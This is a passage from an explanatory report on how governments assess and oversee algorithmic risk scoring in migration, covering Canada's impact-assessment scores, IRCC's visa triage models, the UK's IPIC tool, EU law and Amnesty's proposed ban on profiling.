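| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
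| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties for each level. The table lists the main duties in the 2023 version. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and senior officials' accountability, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

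| Level | Score | Main duties, added to those of the level below |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | Publish the assessment and a general explanation of common decisions |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Have at least one expert review the system, tell applicants about it, and explain each refusal to the person refused |
| III, high | 51–75% | Have at least two experts review it, get approval from the department's top official, and leave the final decision to a human |
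| IV, very high | 76–100% | Get approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose a department's tool scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, which is level III. The tool stays at that level with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 the department deducts 15 per cent from the risk score, leaving 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, which is level II. The extra point, which might come from a better audit trail, would release the department from the duty to have a human make the final decision.

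Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, at the start of the design and again before launch, and they must publish the final result. The secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for safeguards, because a department gets no credit for something it can't confirm. It has the opposite effect for risks, because a department that has never looked for a problem gets the same low score as one that looked and found nothing.

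### What a right is worth in points

Published assessments show how many points individual answers earn. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), for example, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) assessed two tools that sort work permit applications. The tools scored 52 risk points, which put them at level II, and 22 of these came from questions about data. Using several data sources added 4 points, as did connecting to other IT systems.

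Five questions concerned the impact of the decision. One covered rights and freedoms, another covered equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy together, and the other three covered health, economic interests and the environment. Officials chose "little to no impact" every time, for one point each.

A worse rating would probably have made little difference. Officials rated how long the effects last on a similar four-step scale, where the second step was worth 2 points, so each step seems to add one. If so, a "very high impact" on rights would have scored 4 points instead of 1. The three extra points are fewer than the 4 the tools got for connecting to other IT systems. The secretariat has since revised the questionnaire, so the weights may have changed.

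Jacobs and Wallach would call "impact on rights" a construct, something officials can't observe directly and have to infer. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an impact is a category that an assessment's designers construct to stand in for harm, and that it may leave out harms the people affected care about. If Ama missed her sister's wedding while waiting for a visa, officials could record that only under headings such as "rights" or "health", or in their answers on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed.

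The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists revised questions that are closer to the problems found in real systems. Officials must now state which human rights frameworks they considered and whether they have checked if any input could be a proxy for a protected characteristic. They must also state whether they have compared the system's performance for people of different races, languages and ages, and how bad it would be if the system wrongly overlooked someone. But a department can truthfully tick "yes" after a poor check, and it still rates the seriousness of its own system's effects.

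### How Canada sorts visitor visas

In 2018, IRCC started using machine learning to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it added a third model for all other countries, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister. If Ama applied to visit Canada, this third model would sort her application.

The models identify routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and automatically approve the eligibility part. An officer then checks for security problems and criminal records, and makes the final decision. All other applications are sorted by complexity and go to an officer for a full review. The models never refuse an application or recommend a refusal. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary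 Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the eligibility check on a simple application takes 87 per cent less time with the models.

Each model is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a result. In an invented example, the first question is whether the applicant has had a Canadian visa in the past ten years, and the second is whether she left on time. If both answers are yes, the model approves her eligibility. Ama has never travelled abroad, so she would go to an officer after the first question.

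Refusals were rare in the data. If officers approved 90 of every 100 past applications, a tree that approved everyone would be right 90 per cent of the time and would have learned nothing about refusals. To correct for this, the developers leave out some of the approved files during training, so that refusals make up a larger share. IRCC retrains the models every three months.

IRCC explains in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* that machine learning can estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. The training label is therefore an officer's past decision. IRCC keeps the resulting rules secret to prevent fraud. Staff review them before use, and the software can't change them by itself.

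IRCC also sends a share of the automatically approved applications to officers for a full review. This check can reveal approvals that an officer would not have given. But it covers only people the model approved, so it can't find applicants whom the model should have approved but sent to the slower queue. There may be many of them. For a related tool that handles visitors already in Canada, IRCC says that officers approve most of the applications the tool doesn't.

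Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visitor visa system, called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed the three-month retraining. The reviewers also suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain. The system is probably somewhat less accurate as a result, but officials can trace exactly why the software sorted an application as it did.

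The review dates from 2018, however, a year before the directive. IRCC acknowledges on the page where it published the review, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The reviewers also can't have examined the model for the rest of the world, which IRCC introduced in 2022. Level II requires an expert review before launch, and this review did come before the launch, but it was of an earlier system.

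### The department's reasons for "moderate"

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analyses IRCC's assessment of the visitor visa system. The assessment has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and only nine of the risk questions ask for a long explanation. The system scored at level II, "moderate", and IRCC rated its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

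IRCC justified the rating by saying that the system only sorts applications and approves eligibility, using rules that follow the law. It made the same argument for the work permit tools, adding that officers make every refusal, that the department trains them not to let the sorting influence their decisions, and that refused applicants can apply again or go to court. IRCC argued that since the tools can only help people, they cause no negative impacts themselves.

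The argument has some force. A wrong "complex" mark delays Ama's decision, which is less serious than a wrong refusal that would stop her trip. The time officers save could also speed up decisions for everyone, including applicants in the slower queue, if IRCC kept the same number of officers. Suppose an eligibility check takes 10 minutes and the model handles 400 of every 1,000 applications. If those 400 take 87 per cent less time, officers save 3,480 of 10,000 minutes, or about 35 per cent. IRCC could publish waiting times for both queues before and after the launch to show whether decisions came sooner.

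The question on the form is about the impact of the *decision*, but IRCC answered it by describing the tool. In the work permit assessment, officials said the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added 4 points, and then rated the impact of those decisions as little to none in all five categories. Both answers make sense only if "the decision" means the officer's decision in the first answer and the software's contribution in the second.

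A system that only approves people can still treat one group worse than another. Suppose officers would approve 800 of 1,000 applicants from each of two countries, and the model approves the eligibility of 600 from the first and 100 from the second. It refuses nobody, but 700 eligible people from the second country have to wait for a full review, compared with 200 from the first. A rating based on the system never refusing anyone doesn't reflect this difference. Officials would have to compare the queues by nationality to find it.

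### What applicants know

Das and colleagues compared IRCC's assessment and the peer review with applicants' accounts. On 23 September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts, dating back to June 2021, from five Reddit forums about moving to Canada. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics. Three of these concerned visitor visas: why officers refuse people, how long decisions take, and when and how to apply. About 5 per cent of the posts, or roughly 160, fell under these three topics. The researchers read these posts and coded them by theme.

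They describe three asymmetries between the official account and the applicants' experience. In the *epistemic* asymmetry, the reviewers could read the decision tree, while applicants had to guess what would satisfy an officer. One poster's friend had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour stopover and declared C$1,500. An officer refused him for insufficient funds, and the poster asked whether C$1,500 was really not enough.

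The *jurisdictional* asymmetry concerns people's nationality and where they apply. IRCC describes one system that works the same way for everyone, but posters suspected that their passport or place of application mattered. An Afghan living in Kuwait wondered whether to apply with his family or alone, and how much money to show. In IRCC's assessment, Das and colleagues found a reference to bias testing for gender but little about nationality.

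The *temporal-relational* asymmetry concerns waiting and the people who wait together. A pregnant woman in Canada reported that IRCC had refused her parents' and brother's visas. Her baby was due in November, and she feared that another refusal would harm her parents' future chances. The form's closest option might be "reversible", since her parents could apply again, but a visa granted after the birth would be too late for them to attend it.

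The posts can't show that the software caused any of this. An officer made each refusal, and nobody on Reddit could tell whether a delay came from the sorting, a backlog or a missing document. People who got a visa in two weeks have little reason to post about it. Deleted posts, which may have included some of the most sensitive ones, were also missing. Das and colleagues present the posts as individual accounts and don't claim they represent applicants in general.

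The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that the assessment leaves out things applicants need or care about. IRCC's own documents are better evidence than Reddit on the jurisdictional point. IRCC has separate models for China, India and everyone else, so the country of application determines which model sorts a person, even if all three work the same way, as the department says.

IRCC responded to the study in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* (2026), saying that its tools are "primarily rules-based", that officers assess everyone fairly regardless of country, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. "Rules-based" describes how the software runs, but some of its visitor visa rules come from machine learning. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told the outlet that applicants have no formal way to challenge how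 the system sorted them. The records they can request contain no simple note of whether the system played a role.

At level II, a refused applicant is entitled to an explanation that includes the system's role in the decision. IRCC could argue that the system has no role in refusals because it only approves applications. Applicants the model did not approve, to whom the explanation matters most, may then never learn that a model assessed their application.

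### One level for every tool

By late 2023 IRCC had published seven assessments, all at level II, according to its *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament. Six covered visitor visas, spouses, privately sponsored refugees, Ukrainians escaping the war, work permits and visitors already in Canada. The seventh was the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which searches for patterns in past fraud so that staff can pick out new applications for further checks.

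The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool is meant to find suspicious applications, so the argument that a tool only approves people does not apply to it. Its rating relies on other safeguards, namely that the tool does not flag individual files and that its results do not go directly to the officers who decide. These are reasonable precautions, but the score still put a tool for finding fraud on the same level as one for speeding up approvals. Level II covers scores from 26 to 50 per cent, so two systems with very different risks can easily share it.

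Some tools have no score because a department doesn't need to assess a tool that neither makes nor recommends a decision about a person. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists an assessment as "not required" for the tool that sorts study permit applications. In 2022, a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one reason why Canada approved so few French-speaking African students, as few as 27 per cent at one point. Nothing suggests that the sorting tool, which uses only rules written by officers, caused this, but an assessment would be the obvious place to examine whether it makes the problem worse.

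### Assessments without a total

Other governments and international bodies have designed assessments that don't produce a total score. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* lists several, among them the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA in Dutch), which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials, lawyers and data scientists work through it together. They discuss why the organisation wants the algorithm, which data and model it will use, and what staff will do with the results. In the last part, they name each right the algorithm affects, judge how serious the interference is, and assess whether it is proportionate.

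For Canada's visitor visa system, the method would begin with the rights to equal treatment and, for people visiting relatives, family life. The saving in officers' time is good evidence that the system serves its aim. Officials would then have to consider milder options, such as fully reviewing random applications from both queues to correct differences between countries. If one worked equally well, they should not go ahead with the original design, however good its audit trail was. A system must pass every step of a proportionality test, and a strong result on one step cannot make up for failing another.

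The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a voluntary method for assessing AI systems, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. Officials using it first analyse the context to decide whether a system needs a closer look. They consult people it may affect, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. They judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it, and how likely it is. Delays to visitor visas are not very serious, but they affect many people, and nobody can undo the harm to someone who has missed a wedding. Officials would record all of these judgements.

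Many organisations multiply likelihood by severity, each scored from 1 to 4. A near-certain delay of one day scores 4 × 1 = 4. An unlikely error that sends a refugee back to torture scores 1 × 4 = 4. The scores match only because somebody decided that the worst harm counts four times as much as the slightest, a ratio no one has measured. The ban on torture is also absolute in European human rights law, so officials can't trade it off against anything. Mantelero and Esposito (2021) consider likelihood and severity for each right separately and don't merge the rights into one figure.

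The EU's AI Act will require something similar. Under Article 27, public authorities must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, including AI that assesses the risk posed by a migrant or helps to examine visa and asylum applications. They have to describe:

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them
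- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The authority reports the result to a supervisor. There is no score, and a worse result doesn't automatically bring extra duties.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems have longer under transitional rules adopted in 2024. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and the deadline for AI in the EU's large migration databases, including ETIAS, is the end of 2030. Article 27 doesn't apply to software that falls outside the high-risk category, as the German government argues its monitoring tools do.

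Under the AI Act, the public will learn less about migration systems than about others. Authorities normally have to enter a summary of the assessment in a public EU database. The 2024 text exempts migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement from this requirement and puts their remaining entries in a section closed to the public. Chiara and Galli compare the EU's assessments for data protection, AI and large online platforms, and treat publication and outside control as central questions for all three.

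There is little evidence yet on how well officials carry out these broader assessments, and it is not encouraging. In a December 2025 report on high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) described interviews with developers and users of such systems, including some in asylum. Many had considered data protection and some had considered bias, but they often didn't know how to assess effects on other rights. The contradictory register entry on the human rights assessment of the Dutch visa profiles suggests that even a country with a good method may apply it carelessly. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that how well assessments work depends on the incentives of the institutions that carry them out.

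### Whether a total hides serious harm

Critics of scoring argue that adding up answers lets a strong safeguard cancel out a serious breach of rights. In law, a safeguard can't do this, so a tool that discriminates without justification is unlawful even if it has a thorough audit trail.

In Canada's formula, safeguards cancel fewer risk points than this suggests, because the deduction is never more than 15 per cent. A system with more than about 89 per cent of the risk points stays at level IV whatever its safeguards. The deduction can change the level of a system near a boundary between levels. For instance, a system with 87 to 99 risk points drops from level III to level II if it has enough mitigation points.

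The bigger problem is that severe harm alone can't put a system in level III. The 20 questions on impact are together worth 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answer to every one of them, and no points for anything else, would score 31 per cent, which is "moderate". No real system would score this way, since harmful systems usually use personal data, which adds points. But a system can reach level III only if it also gets points for matters like data sources and IT connections.

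Canada could fix this and keep the points. The secretariat could set a rule that a "high" rating for any right puts the system at level III or above, whatever the total. Departments would then have a stronger reason to choose "moderate", so the secretariat could also have the expert reviewers check the ratings against results by nationality. Currently, a department that chooses "little to no impact" has to give its reasons but doesn't have to produce figures.

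Defenders of the score reply that it at least triggers obligations. At level II, a department must commission a review, notify applicants and explain refusals, whether or not its officials think this is necessary. By contrast, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was free to decide that its advances model called for only minimal concern. No rule required it to bring in an outside expert when it found a gap for non-UK nationals, and Article 27 of the AI Act would not require this either.

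The reply is partly right. Das and colleagues could criticise IRCC's reasoning because IRCC had to publish it, but publication is compulsory at every level, whatever the score. The duties that do depend on the score have had a weaker effect in this case. The review predates one of the models, and the explanations may not mention the sorting.

A higher score would not have changed much for IRCC either. At level III, it would have needed a second expert, more training, more published information and its top official's signature. The most demanding requirement is that a human make the final decision, and IRCC already meets it for visitor visas. IRCC's case for a low rating depends heavily on the officer who makes that decision, but the questionnaire does not measure how much attention the officer gives each file.

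## Human review and the case for banning risk scores

When critics object to a score, governments usually answer that a person decides. IRCC points to the officer who makes the final decision, as do the Dutch foreign ministry for its visa profiles and Britain's Home Office for age estimates. This answer matters legally because several of a migrant's rights depend on someone with the power to decide actually considering the case.

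### Rights that depend on a person

Individual assessment is the clearest example. An officer deciding on Ama's visa has to consider her own job, savings and ties, regardless of what other nurses from Accra have done. If the officer refuses her, EU visa law also entitles her to reasons and an appeal. An officer who refused her because the software marked her red could not honestly explain the refusal without knowing why it did so. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights adds a right to an effective remedy for anyone with an arguable claim that the state has breached their Convention rights, but Ama can hardly use it to challenge a score she has never heard of.

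The strictest protection is the ban on sending anyone back to torture. In Saadi v Italy (2008), Italy wanted to deport a Tunisian man whom it considered a terrorist threat, and the British government intervened to argue that judges should weigh the danger he posed against the risk he would face. The European Court of Human Rights refused to weigh them, because the ban has no exceptions. A government therefore can't defend a wrongful return by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes than officers did. Reducing mistakes is still a good reason to improve the procedure.

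Group statistics can still help a person who fears return. In 2007 the same court held that a Somali man from a persecuted minority did not have to show that he was in more danger than other members of the group. Low figures are much weaker grounds for refusing protection. Germany's Federal Administrative Court had treated a yearly risk of about 1 in 800 of being killed or injured in a war zone as far too low to qualify for protection. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not require a minimum ratio of casualties to population and must consider all the circumstances.

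Caseworkers can only weigh the circumstances they see. The Home Office has been giving asylum caseworkers AI software that summarises interviews, and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, has warned that these summaries can contain errors or invented details, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*. A summary that leaves out a scar or a date could decide a case even though the software gives nobody a score. In a written answer, *Asylum*, the minister Norris (2026) said that officials had assessed the software's effect on equality before the pilots, but that the Home Office intended to publish an updated assessment only after the roll-out.

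### How IPIC recommends people for enforcement

Joseph is a hypothetical Nigerian man who has overstayed his visa and must report to a Home Office centre every two weeks. His file may pass through IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which the Home Office first piloted in 2016. Most of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from documents that campaigners and lawyers obtained under freedom of information law. Privacy International, a London charity, analyses them in detail in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to Britain's data protection regulator.

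IPIC does not learn from past cases. It applies "business rules", which include or exclude people who meet certain conditions, and then recommends an action. Privacy International identified six sets of rules:

- preparing people for removal from Britain
- following up people whose applications failed under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens a right to stay after Brexit
- moving people from reporting in person to reporting digitally
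- dealing with people who report at centres, including "detention on reporting"
- tracing people who have stopped reporting
- cases for the department's sanctions directorate

In Joseph's case, a manager sets up a working group for one type of action and narrows the list with filters. IPIC then lists the matching people in order of priority. A caseworker opens Joseph's entry, which has tabs for documents, reporting, barriers to removal, harm, family and vulnerability. The caseworker then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. The data behind the recommendation can include his nationality, his criminal record, his "associations", and markers for mental illness or a past suicide attempt.

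Managers can include or exclude particular nationalities. The Home Office's equality assessment connects the filters with finding people for charter flights. This is a reasonable use, since a charter flight can only return people to its destinations, and ministers have authorised the use of nationality in removals. But the same filter exists in the rules for digital reporting, where that reason doesn't apply. If a manager excluded Nigerians, Joseph might keep travelling to the centre while an Albanian in the same position reported by phone. Privacy International argues that the filter may lead to direct discrimination, and its use in digital reporting looks harder to defend than its use for flights.

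Caseworkers must give a reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. Under several of the rules, they also have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls such features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. According to the Home Office's training material, reasons for rejection help staff find faults in the rules or the data. This is a sensible use of them, but it reveals only the faults that caseworkers notice. If caseworkers wrongly accept a recommendation, they leave no explanation for anyone to examine.

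The nudge may be weak, because a caseworker can usually pick the reason from a menu. Caseworkers might accept most recommendations because the rules are good or because they are not paying attention, so the acceptance rate alone would not be a good test. A better one would be to put some deliberately wrong recommendations in the queue and count how many the caseworkers catch, much as airports test X-ray staff with images of fake weapons.

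### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office set out its position in a dispute over how much of this material it had to release. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes it at length in its ruling, *Decision notice* (2024). The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations and uses no profiling, that staff are free to reject its recommendations, and that there are no targets for acceptance. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action either, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. The regulator accepted this account and let the department keep the remaining details secret.

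British law, like EU law, counts the automated evaluation of aspects of a person as profiling. IPIC seems to fit this definition, since the immigration inspectorate described it in 2021 as assessing how removable people were and how much harm they posed.

The department also said that it did not use IPIC for decisions on visa applications, removal directions, or immigration bail and its conditions. That list omits detention, but the Home Office had told inspectors some years earlier that the rules for reporting centres covered detention. A caseworker could therefore be considering Joseph for detention at his next appointment because IPIC suggested it. The department explains that the list came from Privacy International's question and that many processes fall outside the list.

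Privacy International filed its complaint about IPIC and a second tool on 18 August 2025, asking the regulator to stop the Home Office from using personal data in both. In May 2026 the charity's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, still showed no ruling. The 2024 notice doesn't settle the complaint, because it was about access to documents, not whether the processing was lawful. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that critics were threatening the regulator with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of complaints.

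The regulator did act on another Home Office system in November 2026. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), inaccurate records had led border staff to wrongly detain travellers for extra checks. When the department introduced a new watch-list system in October 2024, officers could no longer get errors corrected quickly. Over ten days they sent 87 requests to a team that could no longer change the records. An officer might have realised that a record was wrong and still been unable to stop it from flagging the same traveller next time.

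### The harm score and the ankle tag

The second tool in the complaint, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, concerned people on immigration bail who wear GPS ankle tags. The Home Office reviews each person's tagging every three months. Privacy International says the tool calculated a "harm score", which set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag before they could move to a handheld device. The handheld device also tracks them around the clock and requires a fingerprint several times a day. At each review, the tool recommended keeping the tag or changing to the device, and the reviewer could accept or reject the recommendation.

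The minimum time on the tag matters even when a reviewer decides whether to accept a recommendation. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a score of 9 means at least three months on the tag and a score of 10 means at least twelve. A man who scores 10 may satisfy his reviewer after three months that he is sticking to his conditions, but he still has to wait another nine because he scored one point higher.

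Privacy International also found signs of an unpublished policy under which the tool counted any time a tag was out of contact as a breach of bail. A tag can lose contact because its wearer has removed it or because its battery has died. A reviewer could ask the wearer which had happened, but under such a policy the tool would count both as breaches.

The Home Office used the tool for all 1,768 reviews it carried out during a 12-week period in 2023. It says it stopped in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient, and in April 2024 it told a law firm that staff were doing the reviews by hand. But in May 2024, its letter to another firm about a client referred to a recommendation from an automated support tool. The letter may have concerned an old recommendation or reused old wording. The department never made a separate data protection assessment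 for the tool and instead relied on the one for IPIC, which has no harm score of this kind.

### How far officials follow a score

Researchers can partly test the claim that a person decides by studying how people respond to algorithmic advice. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants saw an invented case, a prediction about it and evidence that contradicted the prediction. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had, but they followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether they thought it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third, with 1,345 civil servants, possibly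 because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just made officials wary.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) cites this study as evidence that officials defer to AI. The study suggests only that people don't defer to software more than they would to a colleague. It doesn't show that they ignore software or colleagues.

In a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including the statistician Kosuke Imai decided at random, for each of about 1,900 arrested people, whether the judge would see a risk score before setting bail. The score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall, and a 2025 analysis found that it did not make them more accurate. The Dutch trial with 42 visa officers also found no clear effect.

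These results favour governments, but none of the experiments closely resembles IPIC. The Wisconsin experiment involved only one judge, a senior official with time set aside for each person. IPIC's users work through a queue and must give reasons only when they disagree with it. The results also weaken one argument for scores, because a score that barely affects decisions can't improve them much. It can still save time, as Canada's automatic approvals do, but the fairness of the system then depends on who gets the quick route.

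### When the score is itself the decision

Under EU law, a risk score can count as an automated decision even if a person formally makes the final one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled differently, neither organisation would have owed her an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had formally decided nothing.

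Under the ruling, a migration authority has to consider how much the score determines the decision, not just who signs the letter. The harm score is a strong candidate for being covered by the ruling, because it set the minimum time on the tag. The Dutch visa tracks are a weaker one if the finding from the ministry's trial, that the track doesn't influence officers, is correct. Their status would also depend on whether a longer investigation counts as a serious enough effect.

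British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it does not bind them, because it came after Brexit. Parliament has also changed the British rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced Article 22 with a more permissive version:

- A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it.
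- Organisations may now make most such decisions, provided that they tell the person and let her comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.
- Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.
- Ministers can issue regulations that define which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

The Act gives people like Joseph the right to contest a serious decision and to ask for human intervention if software alone makes it. But if a caseworker glances at the software's recommendation and accepts it, the Home Office will say that the human involvement was meaningful and that those rights don't apply. Joseph could still apply for judicial review, but he would first need to know about the recommendation. Some of IPIC's recommendations may fall under the stricter limits because it uses health markers, but only if a court or the regulator finds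 that the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful.

### Explanations, secrecy and gaming

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain (C-203/22). An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the company that ran the check had used her data to reach that result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

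For example, the explanation to Joseph might be that IPIC recommended him because he has a valid passport and no appeal pending. If he did have an appeal pending, he would see the mistake at once. The Home Office objects that people who know the criteria could make sure their cases get a low priority. Privacy International replied that people would also need to know the weights and be able to change the relevant facts. The regulator accepted that disclosure "would be likely" to help people evade immigration controls. "Would be likely" is the lower of the two legal standards for withholding information.

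The strength of the gaming argument depends on what the Home Office would disclose. Joseph can't change his nationality or age, but he could hide his passport or file a hopeless claim to create a barrier to removal, so publishing the full rules is risky. Telling him which facts led to his selection, after he has been selected, is less risky, and publishing how often IPIC recommends each nationality for detention would help hardly anyone game the system.

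In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) calls IPIC opaque and recommends stronger freedom of information law, a proper public register of government AI tools, and strict regulation of high-risk systems before officials use them. Chiusi writes that outsiders cannot even find out whether Cerberus, a Home Office project for spotting threats at the border, uses fixed rules or machine learning. Without knowing that, they cannot tell whether to ask for the rules or for the training data.

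### Amnesty's case for a ban

Amnesty thinks that better explanations and better reviewers would leave the main wrong in place. In June 2026 it called on governments to ban risk profiling in migration, welfare and law enforcement, whether the software uses machine learning or fixed rules, and even if a human makes the final decision. The ban would cover scores for overstaying. Its strongest argument runs as follows:

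1. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to break a rule from how people with similar recorded characteristics behaved.
2. The person has usually done nothing that would justify suspicion. The state treats her as a suspect because of what others did.
3. A more accurate score does not cure this, because even a correct group average is wrong about many members of the group and gives them no chance to be the exception.
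4. Past discrimination has affected the records, so the people who bear this treatment tend to belong to groups that were already worse off.
5. A human reviewer comes too late, because the unequal treatment happens when the software selects someone for a check.

The argument is strong when applied to visa scores. In the first example of Ama's score, the threshold picked out 20 applicants, 17 of whom would have gone home on time. Even if the officer made no mistakes and approved all 17 visas, those applicants would still have faced questions and delays that others did not, because of people they had never met. Lady Hale reasoned similarly about the Roma passengers at Prague airport.

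Amnesty distinguishes profiling from facts about an individual. An officer can ask Ama why her employer reports one salary and her bank statements show another, and she can answer, but she can't answer for the behaviour of other first-time travellers. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for crime. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a criminal offence. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and it does not generally apply to predictions of visa overstaying.

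The distinction is not completely sharp, because evidence about an individual also relies on generalisation. A mismatch in salaries is suspicious only because people with mismatched papers are more often lying. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that nearly all evidence works like this, and Amnesty accepts, citing Schauer and another scholar, that it would be "hard to imagine government functioning" without generalising. The distinction is still useful because Ama is responsible for her own papers and can explain a mismatch in them, but nobody can explain away a group average.

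Amnesty concludes from its survey of 133 academic publications that nobody can reliably measure the risk of fraud or crime. This is a weaker argument against a visa score built on reliable exit records, but the objection about group statistics applies to such a score just as much.

The ban would affect some parts of IPIC more than others. A rule that picks out people with valid passports and no pending appeals uses facts about each person and predicts little. An assessment of the harm someone might do, based partly on whom they associate with, is much closer to what Amnesty wants to ban. Since most of the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of IPIC the ban would allow.

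### Officers generalise too

Defenders of scores reply that officials also judge people by group, and that officials' generalisations are harder to see. No software was involved at Prague airport, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had their own bias. Amnesty itself writes that profiling raises the same human rights issues whether or not it is automated.

Officials also disagree sharply with each other. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one Miami judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same court. Software would at least apply one standard to everybody. But software trained on these judges' decisions would average out their differences while keeping any prejudice that most of them shared.

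A score is easier to audit in principle. Amsterdam could run its model on thousands of files and count the wrongful flags by nationality, which nobody can do with a caseworker's hunch. But this helps only if outsiders get the results, and they mostly don't for IPIC and the British marriage checks. An error in a scoring system also affects every file it scores, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the files they handle.

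The most useful evidence would come from a trial in which people are selected for checks from the same files by officers with a score, by officers without one, and by lottery. The trial would compare who gets checked and what the checks find. Amsterdam came close to this, but its pilot was too small. If officers without a score turned out to be the most biased of the three, banning only the software would make things worse. Amnesty could answer that it prefers to replace the software with a lottery, which selects people at random.

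### What a lottery would cost

Amnesty recommends random selection as an alternative, because it gives everybody the same chance of being checked. Amnesty reports that a Dutch national commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, reached the same conclusion in May 2026 in its *Principes voor profilering*.

The loss from banning a risk score depends on how much better than chance the score is. Rotterdam found its welfare model 1.5 times as good as random selection, and the Department for Work and Pensions says its advances model is 2.9 times as good. Suppose that visa scores performed similarly, that 4,000 of 100,000 applicants would overstay, and that officers could closely check 20,000.

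| Method | Overstayers among those checked | Others checked | Checks a lottery would need to reach as many overstayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 800 | 19,200 | 20,000 |
| Score 1.5 times as good | 1,200 | 18,800 | 30,000 |
| Score 2.9 times as good | 2,320 | 17,680 | 58,000 |
| Checking everyone | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

If a ministry gave up software that uses the weaker score, it would have to make 10,000 more checks or check 400 fewer overstayers. Giving up the stronger score would mean 38,000 more checks. At half an hour each, those would take 19,000 hours, about a year's work for a dozen officers. That is about 11 minutes for each of 100,000 applications, and the ministry could cover the cost with a modest increase in the fee.

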